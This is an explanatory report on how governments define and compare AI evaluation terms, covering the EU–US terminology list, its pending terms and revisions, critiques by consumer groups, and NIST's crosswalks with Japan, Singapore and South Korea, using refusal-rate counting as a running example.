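# Shared terminology and taxonomies for AI evaluation between governments

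## Why governments define AI evaluation terms together

Shared terminology for AI evaluation is the set of words and definitions that governments agree to use when they test AI systems and write rules based on those tests. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of an AI model or system's capabilities, behavior or effects. Testers might ask a chatbot several hundred dangerous questions and count how often it declines to answer, or give it a programming task and record whether it finishes. Public bodies on several continents now run or take part in such tests, often on the same few models, because companies sell those models across borders.

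Officials read other governments' evaluation results, but they can use them only if they know what the terms mean. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) argues that a shared vocabulary for discussing risk would help the EU and US build measurements that work in both places. The Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds commercial reasons, including legal certainty and lower compliance costs.

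### One set of answers, two refusal rates

Two government institutes can report different refusal rates for the same answers without either making an error, if they define "refusal" differently. For example, both might review the same 100 answers from one model to harmful requests and agree that it refuses outright in 60, gives a warning and then part of what the user wanted in 20, and complies in 20. The first institute counts only outright refusals and reports a refusal rate of 60%. The second counts every answer that withholds something, including the 20 partial answers, and reports 80%.

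If the gap were always 20 points in the same direction, readers could learn to correct for it. It isn't, because models differ in how often they answer partially. Add a second model that never does:

| | Full refusals | Partial answers | Full compliance | Rate without partial answers | Rate with partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 80% |
| Model B | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 70% |

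Model B refuses more often by the first institute's count, but model A refuses more often by the second's. A minister who sees a 60% refusal rate for A from one institute and 70% for B from the other would pick B. If the institutes had swapped models, the minister would pick A.

Researchers do split in this way. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and reported a "strict" refusal rate that leaves partial answers out. They also found that nine of 18 frontier models tended to hedge but help on the riskiest prompts, which a yes/no measure of refusal cannot pick up. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, draws the line at the other end. It sorts responses into five strategies, from direct refusal to full compliance, and treats everything short of full compliance as a variety of refusal. (Its partial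 answers are vaguer than the ones in the example: they offer general information that nobody could act on, with no explicit "I can't".)

The middle category also causes most of the problems when people label answers by hand. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three authors labelled responses to 450 prompts and compared their majority verdict with that of WildGuard, a program that classifies responses. The verdicts matched for 89.5% of the responses. The disputed responses were mostly ambiguous, such as those where the model asked for clarification, or cited a limitation and then helped a little.

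*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government institutes from several countries. The paper defined the refusal rate by explicit refusals, but the Cantonese reviewers also found implicit ones, where the model steered the user towards something harmless without saying no.

Gaps can also arise from how judges read the answers. The example assumes that both institutes read each answer the same way, but real judges may not. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports pilot data in which two AI judges agreed on whether a response was a refusal for 97.9% of 2,376 responses from Google's Gemini. They agreed much less on "unsafe compliance", and switching from one judge to the other changed its overall rate from 6.4% to 17.4% on the same responses. The figures don't show why the judges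 disagreed, but they suggest that agreement on one term is a poor guide to agreement on a related term.

### What a definition does in a report, a standard and a law

Readers of a test report need its definitions to interpret its numbers. If one institute states that it counted only full refusals and gives the totals for all three types of response, another can recalculate the result under its own definition in a few seconds. An unusual definition therefore does little harm in a report if the institute states it and publishes enough detail for others to recalculate.

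A technical standard is a published set of common rules that companies usually follow by choice, though a contract or regulation can make it compulsory. Its definitions determine what a claim of conformity means. Suppose a standard required a refusal rate of at least 70%. Whether Model A passed would depend on how the definitions clause defined the term. Drafters of international standards and EU laws follow a rule that a definition must not contain a requirement. The duty goes in a separate clause that uses the defined term, so changing the definition changes the duty even if the wording of that clause stays the same.

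Definitions matter even more in a law. Suppose a statute required developers to notify a regulator whenever a model's refusal rate fell below 70%. The developer of model A would have to notify the regulator or face a penalty if refusals were counted narrowly, but would have no such duty if they were counted broadly. A court would ultimately decide what "refusal" meant, and the legislators who chose the word may have cared less about measurement than about who should bear the burden.

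This is why one word can carry different duties in different places. "Evaluation" in a report describes something a tester did, while in a standard it may name a step that a company has to document. The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) to evaluate them. Governments can agree on what the word means without agreeing on any of these duties. The EU–US list states that "complete harmonisation" was not its goal and that it leaves out words legislators were still defining.

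### Four contested words

Four terms cause most of the difficulty. Official definitions of "evaluation" differ on whether testers must fix their criteria in advance, which would exclude much exploratory testing. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find flaws, but people disagree about who may do it and whether a flaw means a security hole or any harmful behaviour. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time, but governments disagree on whether to identify one by its capabilities or by the computing power used to train it. "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, whereas a financial regulator would take it to mean the risk of a whole banking system failing.

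### Kinds of vocabulary and kinds of definition

Governments can define terms in several formats, some of which commit them to more than others. A glossary lists terms with their definitions. A typical one is the *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. The *Glossary of Terms* takes its entry for "accountability" from the EU–US list. A taxonomy groups terms into classes by how they relate, and the grouping is rarely neutral. A taxonomy for the example might put "full refusal" and "partial answer" together under "non-compliance", which would settle the argument in the second institute's favour.

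A crosswalk is a table that sets the terms or requirements of two frameworks side by side. One row would match one institute's "refusal" with another's "full refusal", so a reader could convert between them. In parallel glossaries, each side defines the same terms in its own way. "Refusal" would appear in both with different meanings, and readers would have to work out how the two relate. Both formats let each side keep its own definitions, so they are easier to agree on than a single glossary.

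The documents also define terms in different ways. Most definitions are descriptions, such as "a refusal is an answer that declines the request". A description is easy to read and covers unforeseen cases, but readers must use their own judgement to classify the 20 partial answers. A threshold definition uses a numerical cutoff. For example, an institute could count an answer as a refusal if it supplies fewer than half of the steps the user asked for. Two readers who count correctly will then agree, even though an answer just under the cutoff may be as harmful as one just over it. Lawmakers have used similar thresholds for AI models, based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

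The remaining option is to define a term by procedure, so that a refusal is whatever a stated method labels as one. Weidener and colleagues came close to this. For all but one of the models, they had three AI judges label each response and used the most common label, or the most restrictive one if all three differed. Another team can repeat that procedure exactly, but the meaning of "refusal" then depends on the judges. Changing the judge can change a result considerably, as the jump from 6.4% to 17.4% shows.

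A single government office may need more than one type of definition, because analysts mapping an industry and judges deciding whether a statute applies need definitions for different purposes. For example, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre drew up an operational definition and a taxonomy of AI for its own monitoring work, published in *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, alongside the legal definition that the Commission had proposed for the AI Act.

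### The bodies that write the definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019. Its definition of an "AI system" has since spread widely. In July 2022, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write technical standards through national committees, jointly published *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, usually known by its number, ISO/IEC 22989. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in 2023.

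The EU and the US set up the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 as a forum for their officials. The council published its AI roadmap in December 2022 and the first edition of its term list, the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2023. The American experts who worked on the list included staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which had published its own AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The second edition of the list, published in 2024, uses the OECD's definition of an AI system.

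Most of this work was on paper until 21 November 2024, when institutes and offices that test AI models launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France is represented both directly and through the EU, and China is not a member. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) sets the aim of a "common technical understanding" of safety risks and of ways to reduce them.

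Governments already had a reason to want shared terms. The first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had raised the issue of how much small differences in method can affect results, according to NIST's November 2024 fact sheet on the Network's launch.

The United States was the first chair. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the Network's first best-practice document in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That document covers scoring criteria, which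 are needed to settle a dispute like the one over the 20 partial answers.

### From agreed words to changed practice

The work has a rough order, though the roles of the bodies involved often overlap. Officials choose which terms to define and draft a wording for each. Where they cannot merge two definitions, they compare them and keep both. Permanent bodies such as ISO/IEC and the OECD settle wording that can outlast any one negotiation. Someone then has to test the wording on cases, such as whether a program that automatically attacks a model counts as a red team. For some terms, legislators replace the description with a number. Finally, testers turn a definition into a procedure that a colleague in another country can follow.

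Governments can agree on shared terms without changing what they do. When the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council roadmap appeared, Science|Business' *EU and US set out plan to create rules of the road* (2022) noted that Brussels and Washington had agreed to draw up shared terms while remaining "a way apart" on regulation. The roadmap itself acknowledges that the two may differ over who should be responsible for assessing risk and how much to leave to voluntary measures. Two governments can adopt the same definition of "evaluation" while one requires evaluation and the other only recommends it. The important outcome is whether any government tests, reports or regulates differently because of the shared terms.

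## Choosing terms and drafting definitions: the EU–US list

In May 2022 the EU and the US announced that they would write a joint roadmap on evaluating AI, and the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published it that December. Officials gave examples of terms that needed shared definitions: trustworthy, risk, harm, risk threshold, bias, robustness, safety, interpretability and security. They also planned three expert groups, one on terminology, one on standards and tools, and one on monitoring risks.

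The other joint work was supposed to use the agreed terminology. For example, the two sides planned to use the terms to decide which metrics belonged in a shared online repository of ways to measure trustworthiness. Some people hoped for much more. Science|Business reported that Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, wanted companies to be able to comply with both regimes using a "single set of tools". The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU wanted common testing standards to lead to mutual recognition, where each side's regulators accept the other's checks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, read the plan as more modest, with the two sides keeping their own rules and making them work together by agreeing on what key words mean.

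The terminology group published 65 definitions in May 2023, about six months after the roadmap, and a revised edition in April 2024.

### Selecting the 65 terms

The experts asked whether each candidate term was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI (one that matches precautions to the danger) and whether defining it would advance EU–US cooperation. They then sorted the terms into two categories. "Foundational" terms were essential to the risk-based approach, and both sides already defined them. "Pending" terms were off limits for the time being because a legislature or another institution was working on their definitions. For the foundational terms, they compared existing definitions from official documents, standards and academic literature and looked for the closest match.

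The EU–US list groups its terms into five clusters: AI lifecycle (21 terms), measurement (6), technical system attributes (15), governance (2) and trustworthy (21). The "taxonomy" in the title consists only of these clusters.

The list covers only part of what the roadmap asked for. The experts defined five of the roadmap's nine example words: trustworthy, bias, robustness, safety and security. They put risk and harm on the pending list. Neither list has an entry for risk threshold or interpretability.

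The Council's first edition argues that common terms would improve legal certainty and reduce compliance costs. It also argues that different terminologies express distinct "technological cultures", so comparing them exposes gaps and needless differences that the two sides could then work on. On this view, finding a disagreement is useful in itself. This is consistent with the edition's disclaimer that it did not seek full harmonisation, since legal and cultural contexts may call for different definitions.

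### What the two sides put on the table

Each row of the first edition has an "EU definition", a "U.S. definition" and a "final definition", with a source for each. The first two labels are misleading, because few of the entries are official definitions. The US text for "language model" comes from a 2003 paper by Swedish linguists on word prediction. For "chatbot", the US side used the glossary of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, while the EU side used the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The US text for "differential privacy" comes from the British data protection regulator. The columns show what each side's experts proposed, which may differ from the definitions in either government's law or policy.

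Each side seems to have relied on a collection it already had. The EU experts cited the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, a self-assessment checklist that a group advising the European Commission published in 2020, in 15 rows. Many US entries have citation tags in the style that Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, NIST's guide to its AI glossary. Reva Schwartz of NIST worked on both the glossary and the EU–US list, so the US experts probably drew on the glossary.

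That glossary has a different purpose, though. It covers 511 terms, allows up to five definitions for each, and gives at least two for 218 of them. Atherton and colleagues wrote that they wanted to make readers aware of the several meanings in use rather than declare one meaning per term. Two months later, the Council's experts published a single final definition for each of their terms.

The second edition names a group of six experts: three from NIST, one from the European Commission, one from the Brussels think tank CEPS and one from InTouchAI.eu. At least three of them had written sources for the list. Gry Hasselbalch's book is a source for "human-centric AI" and "socio-technical system", a NIST draft that Elham Tabassi co-wrote supplied "attack" and "resilience", and the definition of "discrimination" draws loosely on work by Schwartz and others.

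### How the final definitions came about

The final column gives a source for every definition. The table below uses these sources to count the definitions by how the experts reached them, and separates the rows where both sides proposed text from those where only one did.

| Source of the final definition | Both sides proposed text | Only one side did | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of sources | 13 | 1 | 14 |
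| The experts' "own definition" | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Taken from the US column | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Taken from the EU column | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Identical in both columns | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 27 | 65 |

Where both sides had proposed text and the experts picked one, they chose the EU's nine times and the US's six. Overall, they adopted 23 US definitions and 12 EU ones, but the EU had proposed no text for 17 of those 23.

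The 27 one-sided rows are harder to reconcile with the method, since a foundational term was supposed to be one that both sides defined. Some of the gaps may be editing mistakes. For example, the EU cell for "autonomy" is empty even though the cell beside it cites the Commission's Joint Research Centre. A blank therefore doesn't prove that a side had no definition, but readers can't see what, if anything, the two sides compared.

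The definition of "data poisoning" is a clear example of a merger. The EU text described an attacker who tampers with a training set so that the system learns something it should not. The US text described malicious users who inject false data to corrupt the model. The final version combines the US description of the method with the EU description of the effect. It omits attacks that give the attacker some leverage over the system without changing its behaviour, which the EU text had covered.

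The experts had two different ideas of "safety" to choose from. The EU column was about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that arises, for example, when developers give a system the wrong objective. The US column used an international technical specification under which AI systems should not, in defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. The experts adopted the US text unchanged. It covers harm from any cause, including an ordinary software fault, but does not explain how machine learning goes wrong. The words "should not" also make it read more like a requirement than a definition.

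The experts wrote the definition of "human rights impact assessment" themselves because neither side had offered one. The EU column contained a definition of human rights, and the US column contained a definition of impact assessments in general. The experts defined the term as an assessment that identifies and examines an AI system's effects on rights such as privacy and non-discrimination.

The only row where the two columns agreed word for word was "profiling". Both sides had quoted the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

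The source labels don't always match where the definitions came from. The experts described "reinforcement learning" as a combination of two sources, but the final text is the US proposal unchanged. They also called "input data" a combination, although the US cell is empty and the final text repeats the EU's wording. They labelled "classifier" an "own definition", but it matches the US column exactly. The counts in the table follow the experts' labels, so they overstate how much merging and new drafting took place.

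### Agreement on "evaluation" with an empty EU column

The measurement cluster matters most for government testing, but the EU side proposed text for only one of the cluster's six terms, accuracy. The final definitions all come from the US column, where the experts had copied them from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory commission. The report has a technical glossary in an appendix.

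| Term | Final definition, in brief | What testers need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A technical operation that follows a specified procedure to establish a thing's characteristics or performance | A procedure |
| Evaluation | A systematic judgement of how far something meets its specified criteria | Criteria |
| Verification | Evidence that a system works as intended and meets every requirement in its performance specification | A specification |
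| Validation | Confirmation, from objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a particular use | An intended use |
| TEVV | A framework of methods and metrics for judging whether a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use | A specification and an intended use |

TEVV stands for test and evaluation, verification and validation, and is the US government's umbrella term for checking a system. The definitions suit an agency that buys equipment, because it writes down what it needs and testers compare what the supplier delivers against those requirements. They suit a general-purpose chatbot less well, because nobody has written a full specification for it and people use it for thousands of things. If an institute reports a 60% refusal rate without first saying what rate would be acceptable, most people would call that an evaluation. It is doubtful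 whether it meets the list's definition, because the institute had no criteria for the model to meet.

The experts made one decision in this cluster. The US column gave two alternative definitions of "test", and they kept only the first, without giving a reason. It requires a specified procedure and could apply equally to testing a steel beam. The second described running a system under specified conditions, recording the results and evaluating some aspect of it, which is a fair description of how people test chatbots.

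The EU experts accepted the American definitions without any need for compromise, since nobody put forward a rival text. They may have thought the definitions were good enough. They may also have held back because the AI Act, then still a proposal, was settling related matters, and "conformity", "testing data" and "testing in real world conditions" are all on the pending list. Either way, the EU side did not visibly give anything up, whereas on "safety" it dropped its own proposal in favour of the other side's.

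The evidence for real agreement is better for "validation". The list has an entry for "model validation" in a different cluster, where the EU column quotes a draft of ISO/IEC 22989. The draft and the US commission define the term in almost the same words, as confirming with objective evidence that something fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. The two sides had therefore arrived at nearly the same definition from separate documents before the Council's work. The list has no similar EU text for "evaluation".

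The sixth term, "accuracy", shows a problem with merging definitions. The US text defined it as closeness to a true value. The EU text focused on how well a model predicts new cases, and informally described accuracy as the share of predictions the model gets right. These measurements can give different results. A program that forecasts 19.9°C on a day that reaches 20°C is very close to the true value, but it scores zero if only an exact match counts as right. The experts printed one definition after the other, so both sides could find their own meaning in the result.

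### The terms the experts left pending

An annex to the first edition lists 41 pending terms without definitions, many of them from the draft AI Act. Six refer to people or companies that might have duties under a law: developer, distributor, importer, operator, provider and user. Others refer to things that legislators might restrict, such as emotion recognition, remote biometric identification and subliminal techniques. It would have been odd for experts in a trade forum to define "provider" while Parliament and the member states were negotiating who would count as one.

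But the annex also contains much of the basic vocabulary of AI safety: risk, harm, incident, misuse, foundation models, generative AI and artificial intelligence. "Risk" has no definition, although the first selection question was whether a term was essential to a risk-based approach. The experts also used some of these undefined terms in the definitions they did write. For instance, they described robustness as crucial for preventing "unintentional harm" but left "harm" to be defined later.

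The EU–US list has a stated rule of excluding terms under discussion in legislatures, but the exclusion is uneven. The list puts "training data" and "testing data" on its pending list, yet defines "input data" with wording from the 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

The experts defined "validation" in the measurement cluster but also listed it as pending. This may be a mistake, or the pending entry may be short for "validation data". Machine-learning developers usually divide their data into training data, validation data for tuning the model, and testing data for the final check, and the pending list includes the first and third. In the other sense, validation means confirming that a finished system suits its purpose. The second edition uses both senses, since its definition of "loss function" mentions a "validation set". If this guess is right, "validation" needed a note explaining its two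 senses more than any other term did, but the second edition doesn't include one.

"Frontier model" and "systemic risk" appear on neither list. The closest entries are "foundation models", which is pending, and "systemic bias", which is about institutions that disadvantage certain social groups. "General-purpose AI" is also missing, even though Science|Business had reported in December 2022 that Washington wanted to narrow the AI Act and was warning against placing too much of the compliance burden on the owners of such systems. Readers can at least infer from a pending entry that someone is working on a definition, but they can infer nothing from a missing term.

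### Too much or too little

The sharpest criticism came before the experts had published anything. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, worked with the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a network of 77 consumer and digital rights groups, on *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023), which argued that the Council was the wrong place to define legal concepts. EU product safety and chemicals law already defined "safety" and "risk", and only the EU's Court of Justice could interpret those definitions. National laws and courts dealt with "harm". Other terms were under discussion in the AI Act negotiations or in bills before Congress, and the groups feared that a transatlantic definition would pre-empt the legislators. For example, too narrow a definition of "bias" might leave out kinds of discrimination that EU law covers.

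Monique Goyens, BEUC's director general, said that the roadmap "goes too far" in BEUC's statement *EU-US roadmap on AI risks interfering with EU's artificial intelligence regulation* (2023). The groups released it on 16 February 2023, the day of a public event on the roadmap. Officials answered at the event that both sides would keep full autonomy and that the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council would not produce standards, according to the Council's one-page summary, *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023). Three months later, the first edition added the pending list, which the experts said was meant to avoid interfering with legislation.

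That answers part of the objection. The consumer groups had named six terms as examples of what legislators and courts should define. The experts defined three of them (safety, bias and algorithm) and left the other three pending (risk, harm and AI). No court has to follow those definitions, so the direct threat to legislators was small. The indirect threat is harder to dismiss, because a definition could reach European law through a standards committee even if the Council never wrote a standard. BEUC had pointed out that standards bodies might end up defining concepts such as bias after the AI Act passed, and the experts said they hoped common terms would help the EU and US lead the development of an international standard for trustworthy AI.

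The groups also complained that the roadmap didn't say who should evaluate AI systems. They wanted independent third parties to do it, because a company has an obvious conflict of interest when it checks its own product. The list doesn't settle this either. Its definition of "evaluation" is silent on who evaluates. For "auditability", the US column had described a "systematic, independent, documented process", and the experts chose the EU text, which doesn't mention independence and adds that companies need not always disclose their business models. (The US text really describes an audit, so there was a sound linguistic reason to prefer the EU's.)

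Other critics thought the Council was doing too little. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, welcomed the roadmap but told Science|Business that its objectives for AI standards "lack concreteness". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a think tank in Washington, said a roadmap alone wouldn't protect human rights.

Each contested word that the experts set aside reassured people who worried about pre-emption but made the list less useful to people who wanted it to change something. The experts mostly chose caution, which was probably right for a body without a legislative mandate. As a result, many of their definitions covered technical terms that textbooks already explained.

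### What changed in the second edition

The two sides took comments on the first edition from 27 October to 24 November 2023 and received 34 contributions. The European Commission (2023) used an online form and told contributors it would publish their comments. NIST also invited comments.

According to the Council's second edition, the experts first removed comments about pending terms and comments unrelated to the list or the Council's AI work. The remaining comments addressed 41 of the 65 definitions. The experts revised 21 of these, considered changes to another six, and rejected changes to the other 14 as outside their criteria. They ultimately amended 24 definitions and added 13 new terms, bringing the total to 78. An annex lists "deep learning" among the changed terms, but the document has no new text for it.

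Several changes are clear improvements. The new definition of "accuracy" drops the share of correct predictions and keeps closeness to the true value. The new definition of "data poisoning" refers to malicious actors who "modify" training data, so it also covers deleting or relabeling examples without adding false ones.

The definition of "bias" changed the most. In December 2023, soon after the comments closed, Defense One's *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development* (2023) quoted a NIST official who called it "difficult, but really important" to share an understanding of terms such as this one. The first edition had described AI bias as systematic errors that create unfair outcomes. Under that definition, a reader could argue that a hiring program isn't biased if it perfectly predicts past managers' decisions, even if it rejects more women because those managers did, since it makes no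 prediction errors. The second edition defines bias as differential treatment of different groups and uses "harmful bias" for cases with negative effects, such as discrimination. The hiring program clearly fits both terms. The change partly addresses the consumer groups' worry about a narrow definition, although nothing shows that their paper prompted it.

The experts left "test", "evaluation", "verification", "validation" and TEVV unchanged. They also dropped the EU and US columns. The second edition gives one sourced definition for each new or amended term, so readers can no longer see what either side had proposed. The document is tidier, but it no longer shows where the two sides differ, which is what the authors had said a comparison of terminologies was good for.

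Four of the 13 new terms carry an unexplained asterisk: "AI system", "life cycle of an AI system", "training data" and "deep fake". All four correspond to entries on the old pending list, so the asterisk presumably marks terms that the experts had been waiting to define. They took the definition of "deep fake" from the AI Act and based that of "training data" on the Act as well. They used the OECD's definition of "AI system" and a forthcoming OECD text for the life cycle. At least for these terms, the pending list worked as intended, because the experts waited until another body had settled the wording and then used it.

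The second edition left the other 37 pending terms undefined, including risk, harm, incident and misuse. By then the European Parliament had voted on the final text of the AI Act, which the edition cites, so the main reason for waiting had largely gone on the European side.

### Does silence show consensus?

Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms. The experts took this as evidence of "an emerging consensus" about these terms among people who work on AI on both sides of the Atlantic.

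A rough calculation shows why that inference is weak. Suppose each of the 34 contributors had commented on just two of the 65 terms, picked at random. The chance that one contributor misses a given term is 63/65, so the chance that all 34 miss it is (63/65)³⁴, or about 0.35. That would leave 22 or 23 terms without a comment, almost exactly the actual number, even though none of these hypothetical contributors had an opinion about the terms they skipped.

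The result depends heavily on how many terms each person commented on. If every contributor had commented on ten random terms, the expected number of terms without comments would be less than one, so finding 24 would need an explanation. Consensus could be the reason, but people might also have had little to say about entries such as "structured data". Real contributors don't choose at random. Some choose the terms that affect their own organisation, which makes the lack of comments on other terms even less informative.

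The experts could have used the comments they published to count how many definitions each contributor discussed, or to separate the people who had gone through the whole list from those who wrote about a single entry. A reviewer who reviews all 65 definitions and objects to only five has given some support to the other 60. Asking contributors to mark each definition as acceptable or not would have been better still.

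The consensus also looks broader than it was because, before the analysis began, the experts discarded comments on pending terms, which legislators were still arguing about. Any consensus covers only the terms left after the experts had removed "risk" and "harm".

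## Comparing definitions without merging them

The EU–US experts printed both sides' wording in the first edition of their list but dropped it from the second. Other pairs of countries have kept both wordings. Their final product is a side-by-side comparison that notes where the two texts match.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is usually one of the two texts. NIST's web page *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen crosswalks from the framework to other documents, including international standards and guidelines from Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Some of the crosswalks come from governments and others from companies such as Microsoft. NIST staff check that each crosswalk describes NIST's framework accurately, but they don't endorse the other document or promise that either document covers everything in the other.

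### Japan and the United States compare 18 terms

In April 2024 NIST and the Japan AI Safety Institute published a terminology crosswalk between NIST's framework and the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two Japanese ministries had issued that month. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* has NIST's definitions on the left and the Japanese ones on the right. Four of its rows show how much the matches vary:

| Term | NIST framework | Japanese guidelines | Match |
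|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | Much the same, plus "avoiding significantly incorrect decisions regarding unrelated events" | Close |
| Safety | A system doesn't, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | Companies "should not harm the lives, bodies, and property of stakeholders" | Partial |
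| Accuracy | Results are close to the true values | The AI "works satisfactorily for the requirements" | Partial |
| Validation | Objective evidence confirms that a system meets the requirements for a particular use | No definition | Missing |

The crosswalk has no "match" column, so its readers have to make these judgements themselves.

Even the small difference between the NIST and Japanese definitions of robustness could matter to a tester. A program that reads chest X-rays might stay accurate when the images are blurred, which satisfies NIST's definition. If it also diagnoses pneumonia from a photograph of a cat, it probably fails the Japanese one, depending on what "unrelated events" means.

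For safety, NIST used the same international text that the EU–US experts had adopted as their final definition, but here the Japanese wording is kept beside it. NIST's definition describes a system, while the Japanese one gives a duty to each business that develops, provides or uses AI. NIST's definition also rules out endangering life, even when nobody is hurt, as when a self-driving car runs a red light and hits no one. The Japanese definition covers only actual harm.

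The accuracy row contains a bigger, less obvious difference. NIST defines accuracy as a matter of degree, so a forecast that is 1°C out is more accurate than one that is 3°C out. Under the Japanese definition, both forecasts are accurate if users only need them to be within 5°C. That is a pass-or-fail judgement against requirements, which is close to what NIST calls validation. But the validation row contains only a note that the guidelines don't define the word and a reference to a passage on transparency. Someone who looks up terms one at a time would miss the nearest equivalent, a few lines further down the same page.

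The Japanese column also lacks definitions of explainability, interpretability and privacy, and NIST and the Japanese institute found no clear mention of resilience. The guidelines can still cover a term they don't define, and they have a whole section on protecting privacy. Only the Japanese side defines accountability, education, fair competition, innovation and "human-centric". Its definition of "human-centric" refers to rights guaranteed by Japan's Constitution, and that reference would be hard to keep in a definition written jointly with another country.

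### "No differences noted"

NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, released in September 2024, compares concepts, so it can match passages that use different words. For each of 39 topics from NIST's guidance, it lists the relevant parts of both documents and adds a short comment. The comment is "No differences noted" for 33 of the topics.

The other six comments are more informative. For example, both documents treat adversarial attacks as a risk, but only NIST's framework recommends red-teaming to find weaknesses. NIST's framework also covers how to take a system out of service safely, while the Japanese guidelines cover what to tell people afterwards.

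The second crosswalk marks 33 topics (85%) as "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means that the comparison identified no major conceptual differences, and some differences may still exist. Differences clearly exist for safety, which has two different definitions in the first crosswalk, and privacy, which has only one. For TEVV, the umbrella term for testing and checking a system, NIST matched 21 parts of its framework with nine references to the Japanese guidelines, one of which is an entire appendix. For risk tolerance, it matched seven parts with a single reference. The label can therefore describe texts that agree or texts that only touch on the same subject, and marking these separately would have helped. The topics also all come from the American side, so fair competition, which had a row in the first crosswalk, has none in the second.

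The crosswalk was still somewhat useful to Japan. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) describes it as a basis for two guides, one on evaluating AI safety and one on red-teaming. Both guides came out in the same month as the second crosswalk, in which red-teaming had appeared only in NIST's framework. The institute also translated that framework into Japanese and checked the translation with the US government, so that both countries would read the Japanese text the same way. This check matters because a crosswalk in English can't show whether a Japanese term changed meaning when it was translated.

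### Matching checklists with Singapore and South Korea

The Singaporean and Korean crosswalks match requirements but don't define terms. They are for companies that have followed one country's framework and want to know how much of the other they have covered.

NIST (2023) and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority matched the 19 categories of the NIST framework with numbered entries in AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework. Some matches are too broad to be much help. The category for evaluating AI systems for "trustworthy characteristics", the most relevant one for testers, corresponds to entries under all 11 of AI Verify's principles.

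*Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework...*, a blog post by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, describes how the crosswalk matches AI Verify to the NIST framework. One category can have several matches because the NIST framework is about managing risk and AI Verify is about testing. The two agencies left out AI Verify's technical tests, which produce numerical results, because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them with. FPF points out that companies could still use these tests. For instance, NIST recommends comparing error rates between groups of people, and AI Verify has a test for that.

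The second Singapore crosswalk is much more detailed. NIST (2025) and the Singaporean authority matched each of more than 200 suggested actions from NIST's guidance on generative AI to at least one item in AI Verify. A typical row has "GV-1.1-001" on the left and "Data Governance 8.3.1" on the right, so readers need both frameworks open to understand it. The crosswalk doesn't distinguish close matches from loose ones. Both Singapore crosswalks are closer to an index than a shared vocabulary, although FPF had concluded that the first showed governments could find "a common language".

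The Korean crosswalk is the most explicit about gaps. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA, 2024), which tests and certifies AI products in South Korea, compared its 67-item checklist with the 72 subcategories of NIST's framework in both directions. Four Korean items have no NIST equivalent, while 19 NIST subcategories have no Korean one. A company that follows NIST's framework has therefore covered the subjects of most of the Korean checklist, but one that follows the checklist has covered a smaller share of NIST's framework. A one-way table starting from the Korean checklist would have left out the 19 unmatched subcategories, which include documenting the test sets and metrics used in an evaluation and checking whether those metrics work.

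Some matches look wrong. One checklist question, under a heading about removing bias, is whether developers carefully analysed their choice of "protected attributes". In machine learning, these are usually traits such as race or sex that a system must not discriminate by. TTA matched the question with NIST's subcategory on privacy, although the next subcategory is about fairness and bias. The Korean experts may have meant "protected" in the sense of personal data, but the table gives no reasons for its matches.

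### One glossary with several definitions per term

NIST's 2023 glossary collects definitions from many sources under each term rather than pairing them. Each term has columns for legal definitions, synonyms, related terms and notes. Atherton and colleagues started the glossary as a database in early 2022 and had about 500 terms by autumn. They drew first on standards and NIST publications, then on textbooks, journals and sometimes ordinary websites. They added definitions where people used a word in more than one way, and where they found no written definition, they sometimes borrowed one from a similar term.

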